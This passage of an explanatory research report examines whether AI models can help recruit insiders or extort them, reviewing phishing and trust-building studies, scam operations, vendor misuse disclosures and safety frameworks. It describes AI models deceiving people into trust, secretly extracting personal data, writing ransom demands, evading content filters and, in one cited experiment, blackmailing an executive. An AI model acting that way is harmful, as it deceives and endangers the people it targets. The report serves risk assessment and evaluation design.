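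The kind of personal information also matters. Someone's age and party are weak clues to what will persuade them about school uniforms, but details about their job and colleagues help a phishing email look routine. Francia, Hansen and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Engineered Persuasion* with 180 American workers, who each supplied details about their work and then judged roughly eight phishing emails written by GPT-4o. The least personal emails mentioned only the workplace. The second level added the person's name and job title, the third their responsibilities, and the fourth a colleague and a shared project.

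The odds that a participant would choose to open the link rose by 28 per cent with each level, roughly doubling from the lowest to the highest (1.28³ ≈ 2.1). But participants knew that every email was fake and only had to say what they would do. When they explained their ratings, they said that wrong or vague details made them suspicious. The workers had supplied the details themselves, whereas an attacker who relies on an automated profile will get some of them wrong and may lose part of the benefit.

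However, more information isn't enough by itself. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues gave their models each person's current opinion and the reasons for it, and some models also learned from nine other facts about people. That is more than Salvi's team supplied, but no method added more than 1 point.

| Study | What the writer knew | What the researchers measured | Difference made by personal information |
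|---|---|---|---|
| Hackenburg and Margetts | Personal attributes | Effect on political opinion | None detected |
| Salvi and colleagues, corrected | Six demographic facts | Agreement after a debate | 49% higher odds, possibly by chance |
| Hackenburg and colleagues | Current opinion, reasons for it, sometimes demographics | Agreement after a conversation | 0.43 points out of 100 |
| Caffier and colleagues | Age group, gender, politics, religiosity | Share of a 10-cent bonus | None in one experiment, 2.6 percentage points in the other |
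| Francia and colleagues | Job, duties, colleague, project | Stated intention to click | 28% higher odds per level |
| Czybik and colleagues | Public web pages | Actual clicks | About 1.5 to 2 times as many, with different topics |

None of these studies gave the writer the kinds of facts that recruiters used in the espionage cases, such as gambling, a failing business or hopes for a second career. Knowing about someone's debts could help a recruiter who is offering money far more than knowing their age helps someone arguing about taxes. The small effects in political experiments are therefore weak evidence that a recruiter would gain little from a good profile.

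### From a click to a betrayal

Clicking a link takes a second and usually seems harmless, whereas a knowing recruit has to accept the risks of spying again with each request. Even for ordinary fraud, Heiding and colleagues assumed that few clicks would lead to a payment. Their middle estimate was 2.35 per cent of clicks, so with a click rate of 53.8 per cent, about 1 automated email in 80 would lead to a payment (0.538 × 0.0235 ≈ 1.3 per cent).

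An increase in clicks also doesn't show how much recruitment would increase. In Heiding's trial, the odds of a click were about nine times as high for the automated emails as for the spam. There is no reason to expect the same multiplier for recruitment, because people click when an email looks relevant but would think much harder about committing a crime. Suppose the multiplier did apply, and 1 in 10,000 employees would accept a crude offer to sell secrets. A well-written offer would then succeed with about 9 in 10,000, and nine recruits instead of one would be a serious problem for a large organisation.

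Even the studies that come closest to testing a consequential action are far from testing insider recruitment. Some staff in Bethany's trial entered their passwords on a fake page, which can seriously harm an employer. But they thought they were logging in as usual, so the trial measured whether they could be deceived, not whether they would knowingly help. Caffier's participants knew they were giving money away, but they could give at most 10 cents, and the cause was one that most people approve of. In the first experiment, 90 per cent gave at least part of the money. Caffier and colleagues place such gifts at the low-cost end of helpful behaviour, well short of large personal sacrifices.

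Changed opinions also fade. In one of Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues' experiments, 36 to 42 per cent of the immediate effect remained a month later. That is impressive for a conversation of about nine minutes, but a recruiter needs an employee to keep cooperating after thinking it over, and an employee has far more reason to reconsider than a voter does.

The phishing results apply best to unwitting recruitment and to the first message of a longer approach. Czybik's models wrote emails such as conference invitations and requests to collaborate, which could also serve as a recruiter's cover story. Tai Shen Kuo drew in both of his American sources with consulting work. Such a message only has to get the person to reply to something that seems harmless. Current evidence suggests that models can write one cheaply and that accurate details about the person's work help.

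A recruiter would also care whether people who don't respond report the message. In Francia's survey, as the emails became more personal, participants who didn't intend to click became less likely to report them and more likely to delete them. These were hypothetical choices, but if employees behave the same way at work, a well-researched approach would bring more replies and fewer reports to the security team. A trial that counts only clicks would miss the drop in reports.

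## Can a model build trust over days or weeks and then make a request?

Over a week of texting, a model earned more trust from volunteers than human partners did, and more people installed a harmless app when the model asked them to at the end than when a human did. The trial had only 22 participants, and installing an app is a much smaller request than handing over a secret.

Case officers usually work up to a request slowly. Tai Shen Kuo, for example, asked Gregg Bergersen for unclassified reports before secret ones. Engelsberg Ideas' *The art of agent-running* describes a "long process of development" that leads some sources towards formal recruitment. A test of one email or one conversation misses this stage. It could underrate a model that is more persuasive once it has had time to build trust, or overrate one that starts well but contradicts itself days later.

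### Requests that grow

People who have done a small favour are more likely to agree to a larger one. Psychologists call this the foot-in-the-door effect. In the original experiment, summarised in *Simulating Human Behavior with the Psychological-mechanism Agent* (2025), the larger request was to let researchers visit the participant's home.

| What happened before the larger request | Share who agreed to it |
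|---|---|
| The person carried out a small request | 52.8% |
| The person only agreed to a small request | 33.3% |
| The person got to know the researcher, with no request | 27.8% |
| Nothing | 22.2% |

Familiarity alone added about 6 percentage points, while carrying out the small request added about 31. If recruitment works similarly, a model that chats pleasantly for weeks without making a small request is leaving out the more effective step.

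A test of growing requests needs a comparison group that receives only the last one:

Added effect = (share who comply after the whole sequence) − (share who comply when asked at once)

Both shares must be calculated from everyone who started. Suppose a model approaches 100 people, of whom 60 do the first favour, 30 the second and 15 the last. Half of those who reached the last request complied, but they are only 15 per cent of the people approached. If 15 per cent would also have complied when asked at once, the sequence persuaded nobody. It could still help a recruiter, who can drop people who refuse a small favour before they hear an incriminating request. A test should report persuasion and this sorting separately.

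### Inside romance-baiting operations

Romance-baiting is a fraud in which a stranger spends weeks or months building a friendship or romance by text, then steers the victim towards a fake cryptocurrency investment. For *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025), Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues interviewed 145 people who had worked in such operations in Southeast Asia, along with five victims. Of the workers, 115 were low-level scammers, most of them survivors of human trafficking. The other 30 included managers, money launderers and AI specialists.

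The scam work they described resembles the recruitment cycle. Operators collect basic facts in the first few conversations and drop people who have little money or stay sceptical. They message the rest daily, using scripts. Once a victim trusts them, a senior specialist takes over and asks for the money. In one division of about 300 people in Myanmar, 87 per cent of the staff worked on first contact and trust-building. The paper's summary applies that figure to scam labour in general, but a single division is weak evidence for such a broad claim.

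All 34 insiders interviewed from late 2024 onwards said they used ChatGPT in their daily work, mainly to polish and translate messages and draft replies. None described a model running the whole relationship. The main obstacle was that forced labour was still cheaper than model fees. The insiders also considered the final request too important to leave to a machine.

### Seven days with a person and a model

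Gressel and colleagues tested whether a model could build trust by itself. They recruited volunteers, mostly from a university community, for what they described as a study of how people form relationships online. Each volunteer texted two partners for a week, for at least 15 minutes a day with each. The volunteers thought both partners were human, but one was a model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote most of that partner's messages, while supporting software kept summaries of earlier days and made the texting look human. The human partners worked at the university and had six hours of training. Both partners followed a daily plan based on scammers' playbooks but kept the friendship platonic.

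Afterwards, the volunteers rated each partner on three standard questionnaires about trust and connection. The model scored higher overall (P = 0.007), and the difference was clearest for emotional trust (P = 0.004). The evidence for a difference in reliability was weaker (P = 0.076). The volunteers sent the model 70 to 80 per cent of their messages, and several praised it as a good listener.

Some volunteers briefly suspected that they were talking to an AI, but nearly all decided they were wrong. When the researchers revealed that one partner was a model, 20 of the 22 correctly identified which one. Gressel and colleagues attribute this to hindsight. The volunteers may instead have noticed oddities during the conversations but had no reason to pursue them, since nothing was at stake. An employee with secrets to protect would have a reason to look into such oddities.

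On the last day, the model and the human partner each asked the volunteer to install a phone app. About 10 people (46 per cent) installed the model's app and about 4 (18 per cent) installed the human's. This gap is less certain than it looks. Every volunteer received both requests, so the comparison depends on those who granted only one. On a standard paired test (McNemar's exact test), the gap would be statistically significant only if all four people who installed the human's app also installed the model's. Some people may also have simply wanted the model's app more, because it was a productivity tool and the human partners recommended a puzzle game.

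Asking volunteers to install a free app was a fair substitute for fraud, because real scammers get their victims to use fake investment platforms, and the volunteers had to act rather than say that they would. The request also resembles one way of using an unwitting insider, since an employee who installs a stranger's software on a work computer can let a hacker in. It is a weak proxy for knowing betrayal, because installing a free app takes a minute and breaks no law, and the user can delete it the next day.

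The trial also had no group that received the request on the first day, so it can't show that a week of trust-building made the difference. It didn't test gradually larger requests either, because each partner made only one. The volunteers had agreed in advance to keep talking, whereas a real target can ignore the second message. Even so, 10 of the 32 people who enrolled dropped out for lack of time or interest. A recruiter would count them as failures, which would lower the model's success rate to about 31 per cent (10 successes out of 32 people).

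Gressel and colleagues acknowledge that the human partners were also easier to beat than real scammers, who have months of practice. But the models in the trial are now well behind the best available.

Gressel and colleagues ran three commercial safety filters on 250 synthetic romance-baiting conversations. The filters flagged a few, but always for the wrong reason, such as labeling a friendly joke as harassment. Trust-building consists mostly of kind and attentive messages, so a test that scores transcripts for threats or pressure would also miss it.

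### Closeness, attachment and disclosure

A larger experiment suggests why people warmed to the model. In *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions* (Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues, 2026), 492 students exchanged written answers with a partner for about 15 minutes. Other students or PaLM 2, an early Google model, had written the partner's answers beforehand. When the questions were personal and participants believed the partner was human, they felt closer to the model (4.48 on a nine-step scale) than to real people (3.85). In small talk there was no significant difference. The model's answers contained more about feelings, friends and family, all of it invented, and participants felt closer to partners who revealed more. Telling people their partner was an AI weakened the closeness but did not eliminate it.

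Kleinert and colleagues had also planned to measure trust with a game played for real money. They dropped it because 47.4 per cent of participants handed over the maximum, leaving too little variation to compare the groups. The final request in a recruitment test could have the same problem if it is too easy to grant.

Over longer periods, people can become more attached to an AI even as they enjoy it less. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) assigned 2,028 British adults to talk to a version of Meta's Llama model every weekday for four weeks. The versions ranged from cold to warm, depending on how strongly they encouraged a relationship with the user. People with warmer versions felt about 10 points more understood on a 100-point scale than people with colder ones, and were 6 points sadder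 when conversations ended. They also found their versions more engaging, but that gap shrank from 11 points to 4 during the month. Moderate warmth worked better than strong warmth, so an AI recruiter that was too affectionate might put people off.

Participants in Kirk's trial who discussed emotional subjects also grew more comfortable sharing personal information than those who discussed politics. The gap widened from about 4 points in the first week to 9 in the fourth. A recruiter could use that comfort to learn about personal goals like Bergersen's hopes for retirement.

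People who become attached to a chatbot will not necessarily do what it asks, and the evidence on dependence is mixed. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, followed 981 people for four weeks and found more emotional dependence among heavier users, but people who were already dependent may have chosen to talk more. *Longitudinal Study on Social and Emotional Use of AI Conversational Agent* (2025) found that attachment grew more among active users, but the dependence they reported did not rise significantly.

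In *Malicious LLM-Based Conversational AI Makes Users Reveal Personal Information*, Zhan, Carrillo and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 502 people to an ordinary chatbot or to one with secret instructions to collect personal information. More than 90 per cent of the people who talked to the chatbots told to collect information disclosed some, compared with 24 per cent of those who saw a voluntary form. They mostly gave basic details, such as age, hobbies and country, and mentioned health or income less often.

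The chatbots that asked for information directly, or gave help before asking, collected the most, but people considered them intrusive and often lied to them. Of the 40 people whom the researchers caught giving false details, 33 had talked to one of these versions and 4 to a version that offered sympathy and shared stories. The sympathetic version collected less, but people trusted it about as much as the ordinary chatbot. A test of how well a model assesses people through conversation should therefore count only true facts, because counting everything people disclosed would favour the more intrusive approach.

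### One model approaching another

Because trials with people are slow and involve deception, many researchers use one model to play the attacker and another to play the target. In *Personalized Attacks of Social Engineering in Multi-turn Conversations*, Kumarage, Johnson and colleagues (2025) generated 900 malicious conversations this way, along with 450 innocent ones. The attacker posed as a recruiter, a funding agency or a journalist and tried to obtain personal details, financial information or intellectual property. Each target had an assigned personality, such as high agreeableness or low conscientiousness, and conversations stopped after ten turns.

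Two people and a model rated each attack as unsuccessful, partially successful or highly successful, and their ratings agreed closely (κ = 0.796, where 1 is perfect agreement). An attack that gained the target's trust without getting the information could still be rated partially successful. This suits recruitment, where the first conversations are often meant only to build trust.

Highly agreeable and highly conscientious targets were more likely to fall for the attacks. Kumarage and colleagues consider this realistic because it matches research on people. That match is weak evidence, because a model told to play a trusting person will act trusting, and it may have been trained on the same research. They also cite evidence that people low in conscientiousness are less guarded online, so they could have supported the opposite result for conscientiousness too.

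*The Anatomy of Conversational Scams* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a much larger simulation, which paired eight models with one another in 18,648 conversations based on ten common types of fraud. The scammer achieved its goal in only 4.1 to 5.4 per cent of conversations, depending on the language. The target recognised the scam in 33 to 38 per cent, and 30 to 41 per cent ended without a result.

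These rates are a poor guide to what a determined criminal could achieve, and Yuan and colleagues warn against reading them as real-world success rates. Most of the remaining conversations, between a fifth and just over a quarter of the total, broke down because of a model's safety rules. The researchers also left out OpenAI's GPT models, which refused to play a scammer. The results therefore reflect models' willingness to take part as well as their ability. Conversations were also limited to ten turns, and those without a result averaged more than nine, so the limit may have cut off approaches that needed more time. *CONSCIENTIA* (2026), a simulation in which some agents tried to mislead others, found that manipulation succeeded more often in longer conversations. This may be partly because targets who have already been deceived keep talking.

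### Do simulated targets behave like people?

The best check on simulated targets comes from sales. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (Chen, 2026) used 2,790 conversations between an AI sales agent and real customers of a Chinese matchmaking service, 793 of whom paid. Chen gave a model part of a real conversation and the customer's profile, and asked it to write the customer's next message. Another model then rated how close the customer was to buying in each real and simulated message, from 0 (resisting) to 4 (deciding to buy).

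The simulation was accurate for people who eventually bought, overstating their interest by only 0.09 points, but it overstated the interest of people who did not buy by 0.40. Simulated non-buyers resisted in 13.5 per cent of their messages, compared with 25.1 per cent for real non-buyers, and weighed up the offer in 40.1 per cent, compared with 21.9 per cent. Telling the model that it could be bored or impatient barely helped, because it then made its versions of some real buyers too reluctant.

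However, the simulated customers did not invent purchases. If the same bias applies to recruitment, a simulated employee would keep discussing an offer that a real one would ignore, even if both refused in the end. A test would then exaggerate progress in developing a source more than it exaggerated final agreement. Chen's comparison also covered only one message at a time, so small errors could add up over a whole simulated relationship.

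Simulated people are not always too easy to persuade. The targets in Yuan's study recognised about a third of the scams, perhaps because models are trained on many warnings about common frauds. A friendly offer of consulting work looks more like a sales pitch than a scam, so Chen's result probably better predicts how a simulated employee would respond.

### What may not carry over to insiders

Insiders with access to secrets usually know that strangers may try to recruit them, and preparation helps people resist persuasion. In *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026), participants who completed an exercise about how language models work had 42 per cent lower odds of giving in to an AI's persuasion. If half of an untrained group would have given in, about 37 per cent of a trained group would too (0.58 ÷ 1.58). Habits of obedience may also make training less effective. *When LLMs Manipulate* (2026),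 a study of 120 people, found that the effect of appeals to authority was the strongest and wore off most slowly.

Meeting in person creates a kind of trust that text may not. *The art of agent-running* describes how Jerry O'Shea, a former intelligence officer, prayed with a secretly religious source in a country that did not allow religion, and how this became part of their bond. A source who risks prison may want to meet the other person face to face, which a model can't do.

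But recruitment increasingly starts without a meeting. The FBI has warned that Chinese operatives look for American sources on job boards (Clark, 2026, *The FBI Warns That Chinese Spies Are Using Job Boards Like LinkedIn*). Information Age's *Chinese spies use LinkedIn to target Australian officials* (2026) describes similar approaches to politicians, police and public servants. A model could handle the weeks of messages and leave any meeting to a person, much as scam operations hand victims to a specialist. That person would have to pass for the friend the model had played, or persuade the employee to trust someone new.

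Legal danger is the hardest obstacle to reproduce in an experiment, but it deters people only if they recognise it. Bergersen thought he was helping Taiwan, and someone who writes paid market reports for a consulting firm may see no danger until a client asks for something confidential. By then the employee has taken the money and may find it awkward to stop, or may realise what is happening and report it. A trial with harmless requests can reproduce the weeks before that request fairly closely, because the real target also believes the work is innocent then, but it can't show how an employee would respond to the request itself.

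## How has AI been used in real recruitment and extortion attempts?

As of December 2026, no confirmed public case shows an insider recruited mainly by AI. Recruiters posing as consultants have used language models to translate offers, research people and draft invitations. Criminals have used them to sort stolen data and write ransom demands. The AI companies that discovered this activity could rarely tell whether anyone had agreed to help.

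### Fake recruiters and consultancies

Recruiters can succeed by posing as a consultancy without using AI. In April 2025 a US court sentenced Korbein Schultz, an army intelligence analyst, to seven years in prison. According to the Justice Department, someone who claimed to work for a geopolitical consulting firm contacted Schultz through a freelance work platform soon after he received a Top Secret clearance. Schultz sold this client at least 92 sensitive military documents for about $42,000 and tried to bring a fellow analyst into the scheme.

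In *The Spy In Your Inbox*, O'Neill, who used to hunt spies for the FBI, describes a joint warning from the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. The alliance warned that China's military intelligence services use networking sites and job platforms to approach people with privileged access. A fake recruiter offers consulting work, sets a test assignment, moves the conversation to an encrypted app and pays for follow-up work that gradually turns into intelligence collection. O'Neill adds that online profiles give recruiters much of what they need to identify targets, because a job history reveals someone's access and their posts may reveal their frustrations.

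AI therefore has to improve on a method that already works. It could make each approach more convincing or let the same staff approach more people.

### Two consultancies in OpenAI's records

OpenAI's *Operation “VAGue Focus”* (2025) describes a small network of ChatGPT accounts whose users wrote in Chinese and worked mostly during mainland Chinese business hours. They posed as employees of two media outlets and a consultancy called Visionary Advisory Group, which they described elsewhere as fronts for collecting intelligence. ChatGPT wrote social media posts and biographies for their false identities and translated their messages into English. The messages included an offer of $2,000 an hour for an interview about US economic policy and offers to pay for classified documents.

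OpenAI found some of the network's messages to journalists and researchers on social media, but had too little evidence to judge whether any approach succeeded. The American think tank FDD (2025) argues that the case shows how commercial AI can increase the speed, scale and possibly the success of Chinese recruitment. The evidence for speed is better than the evidence for success. ChatGPT's main contribution to the approaches was translation, which ordinary software also provides. The operators also carelessly left Chinese characters in the menu of their consultancy's English website.

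OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a second case, in which the model did more. Users who were probably in mainland China posed as staff of a Hong Kong firm, Nimbus Hub Consulting, and had ChatGPT draft emails inviting US state officials and policy analysts to paid consultations. The drafts flattered the recipients, promised good pay for vaguely described work and proposed moving the conversation to a video call. One user uploaded screenshots of an American's LinkedIn profile and told the model to tailor the email to that person's background. ChatGPT also answered questions about where federal employees work and what some Voice of America hosts had discussed in past interviews.

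Tailoring the emails to people's careers may have made these invitations more effective, since this kind of personalisation raised click rates in the German university trial by Czybik and colleagues. One user also asked for help installing software that replaces a person's face during live video. A human operator could use it to appear on a call as the invented consultant, which would partly make up for the recruiter being unable to meet anyone in person.

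OpenAI could not establish whether the users sent the emails or whether anyone replied. It also had to infer that this was a possible recruitment effort, whereas in the earlier case the operators' own messages revealed what they wanted. Some requests looked like ordinary recruitment, as OpenAI acknowledges, and real firms do pay officials and analysts for their views. The false Hong Kong identity and the questions about federal personnel make an innocent explanation less likely.

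### Recruiter profiles that led to break-ins

State-linked hackers have also used Google's Gemini models to prepare fake job offers. Google reported in February 2026 that hacking groups were using AI to research targets faster and build rapport with them before a phishing attempt. One North Korean group used Gemini to profile staff at defence and cybersecurity companies for a campaign known as "Dream Job", according to The National CIO Review's *Google Discloses Gemini AI Abuse by APT Groups*.

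Google says such activity "blurs the distinction between routine professional research and malicious reconnaissance", in a passage quoted by The Record, a cybersecurity news site. Genuine headhunters ask the same questions about job titles and employers. A model could avoid helping someone spot insiders to target by refusing all such questions, but it would then be useless to honest recruiters.

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) reports that by November, attackers were increasingly moving from simple prompts to systems of several AI agents working together. DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *AI hacking tool used in US aerospace sector intrusion, Google says* that Chinese and North Korean hackers were using AI to analyse stolen information and impersonate recruiters.

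CoinLab's *Google reports AI-tool tampering in attacks on crypto firms* (2026) describes one campaign against cryptocurrency companies in North America and Europe. Fake recruiters invited people to meetings on a bogus video platform and persuaded them to run supposed technical fixes, which gave the attackers access. The attackers then changed the settings of an AI coding tool inside the companies so that starting it would download more malicious software.

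This campaign worked, and the people who ran the fixes became unwitting insiders. But the only documented use of AI in the deception was creating the recruiters' profile photos, which carried an invisible watermark that Google adds to AI-generated images. A photo of a nonexistent person is harder to trace than one copied from a stranger's page, but the photos probably mattered less than the job offer. CoinLab cautions that AI-generated photos don't show that AI carried out every step.

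### The Coinbase bribes

In May 2025, the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase disclosed that criminals had bribed customer support staff outside the United States to copy customers' names, addresses, images of identity documents and account details. The criminals wanted to pose as Coinbase and trick customers into handing over their cryptocurrency. They also demanded $20 million from the company to keep the theft quiet. Coinbase refused and offered the same amount as a reward for information leading to the criminals' arrest.

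The theft affected about 69,000 customers, and Coinbase estimated it would cost the company $180 million to $400 million. In earlier months, Coinbase had caught some of the staff opening records without a business reason through its monitoring, and had dismissed them.

Coinbase's disclosure did not mention AI, and nothing in it suggests that the criminals needed a detailed profile of each employee. They needed to know who could open customer records and to offer enough money. A model that could only identify support staff as people with useful access who might like extra income might provide all the help such a scheme required, even though it would do badly on a test of finding hidden vulnerabilities. A test of criminal recruitment should therefore measure the ability to identify potential recruits separately from psychological insight.

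### Extortion with stolen data

Criminals have used models to turn stolen data into leverage for extortion, although usually against organisations. In August 2025, Anthropic described a criminal who had used Claude Code, its programming agent, to steal data from at least 17 organisations, including hospitals, emergency services and government bodies. Claude did much of the hacking and helped decide which data to take. It also analysed the victims' financial records to suggest how much to demand, and wrote ransom notes that used details from the stolen files. Some demands exceeded $500,000, but Anthropic did not report how many victims paid.

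Part of this work resembles assessing a potential recruit, since the model had to judge from private records what a victim feared and could afford. But an organisation is easier to assess than an employee. Its accounts show how much money it has, and any hospital fears the publication of patient records, whereas an employee's private hopes and resentments may not appear in any file. The criminal also directed the extortion, so it is a different problem from a model that resorts to blackmail on its own.

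A year later, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) described more heavily automated thefts by suspected members of ShinyHunters, a criminal group that threatens to publish stolen data unless the victim pays. In one theft, which affected about 200 organisations, AI agents did nearly all the work. Across the report's hacking cases, people still chose the targets, reviewed the results and decided how to make money.

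People also seem to have done the most personal part of the extortion. According to O'Neill, the FBI has warned that ShinyHunters often phones victims and sends them threatening texts. The group sometimes makes false emergency reports to send police to the homes of victims or their relatives. Making these threats requires a phone number and an address but very little understanding of the person.

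Anthropic also found that a single French-speaking activist had used Claude to build a search engine for breached personal data. It combined tens of millions of leaked records, including national health identifiers and data from justice-system breaches, with files the activist had stolen. The activist published it on the dark web so that visitors could look up people linked to a political movement by name.

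The profiling studies did not test AI models on stolen files like these, so this case is important evidence that one person with an AI system can link such files on a large scale. But Claude's documented role was to write the software, and users of the search engine would still have to judge which facts gave them leverage over someone.

### Models that talk to victims

A romance scam provides better evidence of a model holding the conversation itself. OpenAI banned a network, very probably based in Cambodia, that targeted men in Indonesia with advertisements for a fake dating service. An AI chatbot posing as a flirtatious receptionist made the first contact. On the messaging app Telegram, human operators used ChatGPT alongside automated replies to build trust. A "mentor" then took over and used ChatGPT to write and translate messages pressing the victim for larger and larger payments.

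This goes further than the operations described to Gressel and colleagues, whose interviewees mainly used ChatGPT to polish and translate messages. The handover to a mentor follows the same pattern of leaving the largest requests to a person. Judging by the scammers' own records, they dealt with hundreds of targets at a time and took in thousands of dollars a day, but OpenAI could not verify those figures. OpenAI also believes the targeted advertisements were a major reason people responded, so the income can't all be credited to the model's conversation.

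The case is useful evidence that criminals trust models to make first contact and build early rapport, but much weaker evidence that a model could persuade someone to become a spy.

### AI laboratories as targets

Recruiters would also want insiders at the companies that build these models. In July 2026, former officials told the House Intelligence Committee that US agencies had not kept pace with China's efforts to steal technology (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress*).

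AI labs have responded by hiring people who understand espionage. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) summarises a Financial Times investigation which found that OpenAI had hired from the CIA and that Anthropic had recruited from US intelligence agencies for "internal risk" jobs that involve watching its own staff. At Meta, even senior vice-presidents need approval to enter the building that houses its Superintelligence Lab.

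Anthropic told investors, in a filing before its stock market listing, that people had sought jobs there under false identities, and warned that foreign states and competitors could put pressure on existing staff. The warning is weaker evidence than the report of fake applicants, because companies list many risks in such filings whether or not they have occurred.

AI's role in planting fake applicants in companies is better documented than its role in recruiting existing employees. In its August 2025 report, Anthropic described North Korean workers who used Claude to pass technical interviews and then to do the programming jobs they had won at American companies. Claude supplied technical skill and fluent English, and the workers did not need to recruit anyone already employed there.

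Outsiders have also impersonated people whom AI staff and researchers might trust. *OpenAI says China-linked group tried to phish its employees* (Fiegerman, 2024) describes a group that posed as a ChatGPT user with a customer support problem. *Suspected Chinese hackers posed as US AI insiders, Proofpoint says* (Stan, 2026) reports that a group aligned with China tried to get the passwords of AI policy specialists by posing as someone from Anthropic and as a former White House official. Neither attempt is known to have depended on a target's personal weakness.

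Hackers who fail to break in may have more reason to seek an insider, because an employee with the right access could make hacking unnecessary. Anthropic describes a Russian-speaking criminal who attacked about 30 AI companies in roughly four days and tried more than a dozen ways to reach an unreleased Claude model, all of which failed.

### What the records can't show

The cases with the clearest results are poor evidence of AI's ability to recruit people.

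| Case | What AI did | What people did | Known result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visionary Advisory Group | Translated offers and wrote posts | Ran the false identities | Unknown |
| Nimbus Hub Consulting | Drafted tailored invitations and looked up information | Supplied profiles and instructions | Unknown, including whether anyone sent the emails |
| Fake recruiters at cryptocurrency firms | Made profile photos | Set up the campaign | Attackers got into company systems |
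| Indonesian dating scam | Made first contact and helped build trust | Pressed victims for money | Victims probably paid, but the totals are unverified |
| Extortion of 17 organisations | Stole and analysed data, helped set and write demands | Directed the operation | Data stolen, payments not reported |
| Coinbase | Nothing reported | Bribed support staff | Customer data stolen |

In cases where an insider is known to have helped, knowingly or not, AI either made the profile photos or had no reported role. Models have also drafted approaches to possible insiders, but the outcomes are unknown. This pattern could mean that AI-written approaches usually fail, or it could result from how companies collect these records.

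An AI company can see what a user types into its model, but it usually can't see the recipient's inbox. Anthropic says its visibility into influence operations ends once they go live, and the same limit applies when a recruiter copies a message into LinkedIn. Prosecutors can recover a recruit's messages and payment records, as they did with Schultz, but a recruiter abroad may never reveal which tools they used to write their messages. Confirming that AI was used to recruit someone would usually require matching the AI company's records with the prosecutors' evidence.

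Companies can also report only the accounts they detect, and they choose which cases to publish. Anthropic says that its cases are the most notable and novel ones it found and do not represent typical misuse, so counting them would give a poor estimate of how common AI-assisted recruitment is. Companies also have an interest in how the cases look, because reports of banned accounts show that their monitoring works and a successful operation they had missed would embarrass them.

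Models that users run on their own computers leave no record with a provider. A user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked OpenAI's ChatGPT to plan a covert campaign against Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused, but the user's later status reports suggested that the campaign had gone ahead without it. The wider effort used locally run models, many of them Chinese, which limited what OpenAI could see. A refusal may therefore lead users to continue an operation where the provider can't monitor it.

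These gaps make the absence of a confirmed case weak evidence that AI hasn't recruited anyone. Suppose that companies detect 10 per cent of successful AI-led recruitments and can prove the outcome in 5 per cent of those. Each success would then have a 0.5 per cent chance of becoming a confirmed case (0.10 × 0.05). If 100 such recruitments had taken place, and the chances were independent, the probability that none had been confirmed would be:

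(1 − 0.005)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 61 per cent

The detection rates are invented, and court cases or defectors could also reveal some recruitments. Even so, a public record with no confirmed cases is compatible with anything from no AI-led recruitments to many.

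## What do AI developers and regulators already test?

As of December 2026, no AI developer or government institute appears to have published a test of insider recruitment. Such a test would be useful because misuse records can't show how often AI-written approaches succeed. Existing tests measure related abilities, such as changing someone's opinion or running a covert social media campaign. The closest published experiment gave models a chance to blackmail an executive, and several did so in most runs. But it tested whether they would use leverage that was easy to find.

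Much of this testing follows from safety frameworks, in which developers list the capabilities they consider dangerous and say what they will do if a model acquires one. Developers publish the results in system cards, the reports that accompany new models.

### OpenAI stops tracking persuasion

The first version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a draft from late 2023, tracked persuasion as one of four risks, each graded from "low" to "critical". Under that framework, OpenAI ran MakeMePay, a test fairly close to the moment of recruitment, in which a model playing a con artist tried to talk another model into handing over money. OpenAI's system card for GPT-4.5 (2025) reports that GPT-4.5 did better than the earlier o1, often by asking for only two or three dollars out of $100. The victim was simulated and had nothing real to lose, but the model still had to make a request and get the victim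 to agree.

The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) no longer tracks persuasion. It tracks three areas: biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, OpenAI now tracks a capability only if its danger is plausible, measurable, severe, novel, and either immediate or irreversible.

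Insider recruitment would probably fail at least two of these criteria. The framework defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and very few recruited insiders could cause that much. Recruitment is also an old crime, so OpenAI could reasonably say that AI adds nothing new unless it allows recruitment on a much larger scale. It is harder to say whether the danger is measurable, since nobody has published a measurement.

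OpenAI said it dropped persuasion because it deals with the problem in other ways. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, quotes the start of the explanation, where the company says that its rules prohibit using its products to manipulate political views and that it builds in safeguards. The ban has little bearing on recruitment, because a false offer of consulting work doesn't try to change anyone's politics. Monitoring is more relevant, because OpenAI used it to catch the two fake consultancies.

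Mowshowitz objects that persuasion is no longer even a "Research Category", the framework's lower tier for risks that need more study. Shyam Krishna of RAND Europe suggested to Fortune (2025) that OpenAI might instead treat persuasion as a matter for society and regulators.

Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, criticised another change that affects persuasion. He wrote on X that the new framework no longer requires safety tests of fine-tuned models, which are models given extra training for a particular purpose. Extra training made models more persuasive in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, so a test of the standard model could underestimate how persuasive a customer's fine-tuned version might be.

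### Google's manipulation threshold

Google DeepMind (2025) added a "critical capability level" for harmful manipulation to its framework five months after OpenAI removed persuasion from its own. At such a level, a model could contribute to severe harm unless the company takes precautions. The current version, Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), sets the level at enough manipulative ability to alter "systematically and substantially" what people think and do in certain high-stakes situations when they use the model. The change must also plausibly add to harm "at severe scale", compared with a world without generative AI.

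Persuading an engineer to hand over secrets would fit the first half of that definition well. The second half is harder to meet, as it is in OpenAI's framework. In April 2026 Google also introduced a lower tier for capabilities that could cause significant but not severe harm. That tier might have suited insider recruitment better, but Google has set levels in it only for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and for AI research and misalignment. Google calls the manipulation level "exploratory" and warns that it may change substantially. The framework also gives no figure for how large a change in belief or behaviour counts as substantial.

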